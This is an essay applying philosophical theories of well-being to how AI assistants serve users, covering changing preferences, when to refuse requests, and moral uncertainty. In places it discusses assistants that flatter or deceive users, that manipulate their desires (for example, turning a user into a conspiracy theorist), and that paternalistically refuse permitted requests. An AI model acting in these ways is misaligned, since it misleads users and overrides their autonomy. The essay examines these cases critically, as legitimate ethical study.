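On the simple desire theory, the assistant needs a model of everything its principal wants for its own sake, how strongly she wants it and for how long. Before ordering the supplement, it should find out what else the woman cares about, because her desire for health determines whether the supplement would make her better off, and she hasn't mentioned it. The assistant can't infer her desires from her behaviour alone. As Gabriel notes, many different sets of goals would make the same behaviour optimal, and everyday choices reveal little about what people would want in an emergency. Choices also reflect what people want for others, as with the father and his insurance policy, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preferences about one's own welfare from preferences that take everything into account.

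An assistant that tries to maximize satisfied desires typically fails by creating desires that are easy to satisfy. If well-being is the sum of satisfied desires, getting someone to want another episode of a show every evening may raise it more easily than helping her become a doctor.

An assistant that follows the informed-desire theory has to establish the facts before it acts. Often it can tell the woman that the supplement damages the liver and see whether she still wants it. But people don't want a lecture before every purchase, so the assistant will sometimes have to predict what she would want if she knew more, and it may then act for an imagined better version of her. In the 1960s, Warren Teitelman argued that computers should work out what people meant and correct their typing errors, an approach he called "Do What I Mean". Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What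 Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, recall critics' complaint that his systems did what Teitelman meant rather than what the user meant. An assistant could make the same mistake about someone's whole life, and that person would find it hard to correct because the assistant could attribute her objections to ignorance.

Asking people what they regret may not avoid this problem. Lyngs and colleagues imagine technology executives arguing over how to measure what users really want. One proposes minimising the regret people feel when they look back carefully on what they did. Another replies that people who regret nothing may not appreciate what they could have had. This could be true of the man with the companion, who never regrets his evenings.

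A hedonist assistant needs to forecast how each option will feel and for how long. Tomašev, Ktena and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, mention wearable devices, conversational signals and people's own reports as possible sources of data, all of which raise privacy concerns. No instrument measures pleasure directly, so the assistant would have to rely on proxies, and even plausible proxies can be poor. For example, a study they cite found that illness accounted for only 20 per cent of the variation in reported well-being towards the end of life. Another measure, the U-index, records how much time a person spends in an unpleasant state, so someone who is never unhappy but never enjoys anything would get a perfect score.

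Even if its forecasts were perfect, this assistant would tend to deceive people when deception made them happier. It would flatter the writer whenever it expected the flattery to make her happier and expected her never to find out. A hedonist can object that people who discover such flattery stop enjoying their assistant's praise, but that is a reason to avoid only the flattery they are likely to discover.

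An assistant that follows an objective list needs a view about which goods matter and how much. It could then recognize a loss when the man's friends stopped calling, without finding out whether he minded. Its typical mistake is to impose the list on everyone. In the dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues, one executive asks whether the company should nudge everyone to get married if psychologists find that married people are happier on average. A colleague suggests letting users choose a philosopher or religion to guide them. This is more respectful, but it gives up the main claim of a list theory, which is that goods such as friendship are good for people whatever they think of them, even for people who choose a guru who despises friendship.

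On a hybrid theory, the assistant has to know both which things are valuable and which of them its principal wants or enjoys. It might suggest that the man spend an evening with his friends doing something he already likes. It could fail by giving up too easily on people who have stopped wanting much, or by crediting people with hidden desires for whatever it considers valuable.

### Desires that the assistant has changed

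*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman with health problems who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow.

The case is harder if the assistant helped change her mind. Suppose developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She now approves of what the assistant did, but she would have been horrified if she had known at the start.

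Carroll and colleagues study such cases with a mathematical model in which a person's evaluation of an outcome can change over time. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He currently rates seeing them at −100, but once he has seen them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further showing at +100. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the AI judges each showing by the desires Bob has at that moment, three showings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it should turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If it judges by the desires he ends up with, even one showing is worthwhile.

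Judging by the desires Bob starts with would protect him. But if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would have to keep him one, even if he later began to change his mind. The desires a person starts with can also lead to misery. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that went by his present ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him at it.

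On Heathwood's version of the simple theory, how well off Bob is at each moment depends on his desires at that moment. The theory therefore implies that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, provided that the figures reflect all his desires. Most people will find this hard to accept. However, Carroll and colleagues observe that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems desirable. If the AI got Bob to take up running, which he hated at first and then loved, the figures might be exactly the same, so they can't show what is wrong with the conspiracy theories. A list theorist can say that running improves Bob's health while the conspiracy theories leave him with false beliefs. A desire theorist could say that the AI has wronged Bob without making him worse off.

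The same problem arises for the man with the companion. Suppose his desire for evenings with his friends originally had a strength of 6, and his desire for evenings with the companion had a strength of 2. After several years with the companion, these strengths have reversed. If he had stayed with his friends, his desires would not have changed.

| Desires used to judge the two lives | Life with the companion | Life with friends |
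| --- | --- | --- |
| Those he had at the start | 2 | 6 |
| Those he has after years with the companion | 6 | 2 |
| Those he has in each life while living it | 6 | 6 |

The companion has left him worse off, better off or neither, depending on which desires count. More accurate information about his desires would not tell us which is true, because the table is already based on the assumption that we know them all.

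Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways an AI could choose and find that each one either allows objectionable influence or makes the AI too cautious. One is to judge by the desires a person would have developed without the AI. For the man, this standard gives the same answer as his original desires, but it would not help the orphan in the monastery, who might never want to leave unless somebody helped him imagine life outside. Ignoring the future doesn't work either, because the AI may recommend clickbait, which attracts people now but loses their trust later.

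The most cautious of the eight rules allows an AI to influence someone only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of desires she might come to have. In Bob's case, this would prevent the AI from doing anything. The rule would also forbid the man's companion, because the desires he had at the start count against it, and it might forbid teaching algebra to a child who would rather not learn it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a definitive answer, but they are cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without one.

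Developers may already be choosing among these rules without meaning to. Carroll and colleagues argue that training recommender systems to maximise clicks over time comes close to judging each moment by what the user wants at that moment. Chatbot training is usually closer to judging by what the user wants at the end, because people rate replies after reading them. A chatbot can then get high ratings by winning people over, for instance with flattery.

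### From "worse off" to "refuse"

Suppose a woman asks her assistant to send most of her savings to her brother, who can't pay for an operation. She may well be worse off, but few people would think the assistant should refuse. Conversely, an assistant may have to refuse requests that would make someone better off. Gabriel gives the example of stealing, which may be in a person's interest even though she isn't entitled to do it.

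Even if granting a request would leave the principal worse off, an assistant should refuse it for her own sake only if three other conditions hold. The assistant must have good grounds for believing that she would be worse off. Refusing must leave her better off, which it won't if she gets the same thing or something worse elsewhere. And the assistant must be entitled to overrule her.

Theories of well-being help with the first two conditions, and they can explain some of the harms of refusing. A refusal frustrates a person's desire to make her own decisions, is usually unpleasant, and may reduce her autonomy, which is on some objective lists. But a large enough benefit could outweigh all of these harms. Someone who thinks people have a right to make their own mistakes may object to a refusal even if it leaves the person better off overall. Fletcher's reply about lists, that knowing what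 is good for people doesn't settle what others may do about it, applies here to every theory of well-being.

How much a refusal interferes also depends on how much control the assistant has. If the woman who wants the supplement can order it from another website in a minute, a refusal hardly interferes with her or protects her. If the assistant controls all her spending, it can protect her much more effectively, but only because it has far more power over her.

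Suppose the man has been spending his evenings with the companion for a few months. He has just turned down a friend's invitation and asks the companion for another long conversation. The companion could tell him something, ask him a question, warn him or decline.

When a user turns down an invitation, an AI assistant might tell him that it is the fifth he has turned down. If he hadn't noticed, an informed-desire theorist has good reason to want him told, and the user can still do as he likes. If he already knew, he learns nothing, and a hedonist may see no point in upsetting him.

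Asking whether he wants to keep these friends would be more useful to a desire theorist, because that desire may be fading but not yet gone. The question could also revive the desire, so it isn't a neutral way to find out what he wants. And if the companion asked every evening, he would soon tire of it.

The companion would need evidence to warn him that these evenings are likely to be bad for him, and the four-week chatbot trials can't support a confident prediction about several years. The companion also shouldn't tell him that he will be lonely, since he won't be. If the only reason for the warning is that friendship is good even for people who don't miss it, the companion should say that thoughtful people dispute this view.

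Declining helps only if he then does something better. Suppose he would get 6 units of pleasure from an evening with the companion, 6 from an evening with friends and 3 from watching television alone. If *p* is the chance that he sees his friends when the companion declines, his expected pleasure is 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 3*p*. This is less than 6 unless he is certain to see them, so a hedonist has no reason to want the companion to decline. A list theorist might count the friendship as worth another 2 units. The expected value of declining is then 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 5*p*, which is more than 6 only if *p* is above 0.6. It might be that high tonight, while the invitation is still open. In a few years, when his friends have stopped calling, he would probably watch television alone if the companion declined.

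### What published proposals would have assistants aim at

Gabriel considers six things an AI could be aligned with: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if informed and rational, her interests, and moral values. He objects to informed preferences partly because a person can have all the facts and still want to harm herself. His account of interests resembles an objective list, with items such as health, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. He thinks people disagree relatively little about well-being, since most accept that it has some core elements like these.

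This agreement is of limited help. Hedonists and desire theorists accept these items only as things that most people enjoy or want, so the agreement doesn't extend to the man with the companion.

Gabriel also finds interests insufficient, and prefers moral principles that combine a person's own directions with limits on what the AI may do. One of his examples is Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. An assistant that followed this principle would keep the man company every evening, even if that left him worse off.

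Tomašev and colleagues think assistants should not harm their users' well-being, but take no position on whether assistants should generally aim to improve it. They recommend that developers state openly which conception of well-being they rely on and allow for differences between cultures. They regard how to balance short-term wishes against long-term well-being as one of the most important open questions in assistant design, and warn that companies may have commercial reasons to favour short-term wishes.

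Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant could offer several plans with different trade-offs between a person's goals and let her choose. This would help someone trying to fit exercise around a demanding job more than the student who wants another episode at midnight, since he would probably choose the plan that includes the episode. They also point out that people adapt to their assistants, which can make measures of well-being less reliable. For example, a man who has come to expect little from conversation may still rate his evenings as highly as before.

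Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a general-purpose assistant should not aim to satisfy preferences. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they can usually weigh cost against quality, so an assistant can reasonably score the options on a single scale. In harder choices, they may have no settled way of comparing what they value. Their preferences also change, and not always because they have learned something, so an assistant can't handle every change by asking what they would want if they knew more.

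They propose that such an assistant should instead live up to the ideal of a good assistant, which society would have to work out collectively. On their account, a good assistant admits that it may not know what a person wants. It puts her values ahead of her immediate requests and respects other people. When someone faces a hard choice, it helps her make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. If the orphan asked whether to leave the monastery, it would help him find out about life outside and let him decide.

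This seems the right way to treat the orphan, and we can accept it without first choosing a theory of well-being. How a good assistant would treat the man with the companion is harder to say. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want assistants to allow acceptable changes in people's values, which can include drift, but not to manipulate people. The man gradually lost interest in his friends while he came to enjoy talking to an AI more and more. Whether that change was acceptable may depend partly on whether it was bad for him.

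Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, argue that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm and should also aim to help people flourish. They recognise that this could lead to paternalism, so they distinguish "consented guidance", in which a person authorises an AI to help bring her immediate actions into line with her deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals for her. People who want an AI that simply follows instructions could have one.

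Consent is a good answer to the complaint that an assistant should not interfere, but it does not ensure that the guidance is good for the person, since she may have chosen her goals badly. The woman who asked her assistant to refuse her fast food consented to guidance and later withdrew her consent. If the assistant holds her to the agreement, it overrules what she wants now, and if it doesn't, the agreement was of little use. She might have avoided this by agreeing in advance on how to cancel, for example by asking on two consecutive days.

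OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a section of the company's rules for its models on how to balance user autonomy with precautions against facilitating harm or abuse. This description does not presuppose any one theory of well-being. A desire theorist can favour autonomy because people who choose for themselves tend to get more of what they want, and a list theorist can favour it because it is on her list. Someone else might regard autonomy as a right, whatever its effect on well-being. The harm could also be to people other than the user. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI hopes that people will use AI to benefit in areas such as health, science, education and work. This looks a little like an objective list, but a hedonist could value all of these for the pleasure they bring.

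Amanda Askell wrote most of *Claude's constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Carlsmith, who doubts that any idealised self has special authority, wrote significant parts of it. Anthropic discusses Claude in terms normally reserved for humans, such as "virtue" and "wisdom". These words describe an assistant's character, but people with equally good characters can disagree about well-being. A kind hedonist might spare the writer's feelings, while an equally kind list theorist might tell her the truth. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals, so the document is better evidence of what the company intends than of how Claude treats people.

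### Acting without knowing which theory is true

An assistant must reply to the writer even though philosophers disagree about which theory is true. Suppose it gives the simple desire theory a 40 per cent chance of being true, hedonism 40 per cent, and the view that knowledge is the only good at stake 20 per cent. As before, the writer's desire for praise has a strength of 6 and her desire not to be deceived a strength of 9. The other figures are invented.

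| Theory | Probability | Value of flattery | Value of honesty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple desire theory | 0.4 | −3 | 3 |
| Hedonism | 0.4 | 5 | 1 |
| List on which only knowledge is at stake | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |

An obvious method is to multiply the value each theory assigns by the probability that the theory is true, then add up the results. Flattery then comes to −1.2 + 2 + 0 = 0.8 and honesty to 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2, so the assistant should be honest.

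But the unit of pleasure was arbitrary. If we use a unit a third of the size, hedonism gives 15 for flattery and 3 for honesty. Flattery is still five times as good as honesty according to hedonism, but the total for flattery is now −1.2 + 6 + 0 = 4.8 and the total for honesty is 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 2.8, so the assistant should flatter her.

To avoid this, we would need to know how much pleasure under hedonism matters as much as a satisfied desire of strength 1 under the desire theory. We can't get this from either theory. A hedonist can compare two pleasures and a desire theorist can compare two desires, but if hedonism is true, a satisfied desire has no value in itself to compare with the value of a pleasure. If Heathwood is right that the best versions of the two theories are the same, they can share a unit, but we still have no way of comparing that unit with the value of knowledge on the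 objective list theory.

One could instead rescale the figures so that the gap between the best and worst options is 1 on every theory. Honesty then beats flattery by 0.6 to 0.4, because each theory is weighted only by its probability. But this assumes that the stakes are equal on every theory, and a hedonist might think the writer's delight matters little. The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the assistant could falsely tell her that the novel is even worse than it is. On the desire theory, this would frustrate both her desires and be worth −6 − 9 = −15. The options would then range from −15 to 3, and the rescaled gap between honesty and flattery would shrink from 1 to a third.

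Without a common unit, an assistant can still look for a response that is reasonably good on every theory. This is easy for the woman who wants the supplement, because telling her about the risk to her liver protects her health, her pleasure and what she most wants. In the writer's case, the assistant could praise the novel's strengths and ask whether she wants to hear what doesn't work. She gets some honest praise, and if she says yes, she also learns how to improve the book. If she says no, she may never find out how weak it is, and a list theorist may still think the assistant should have told her.
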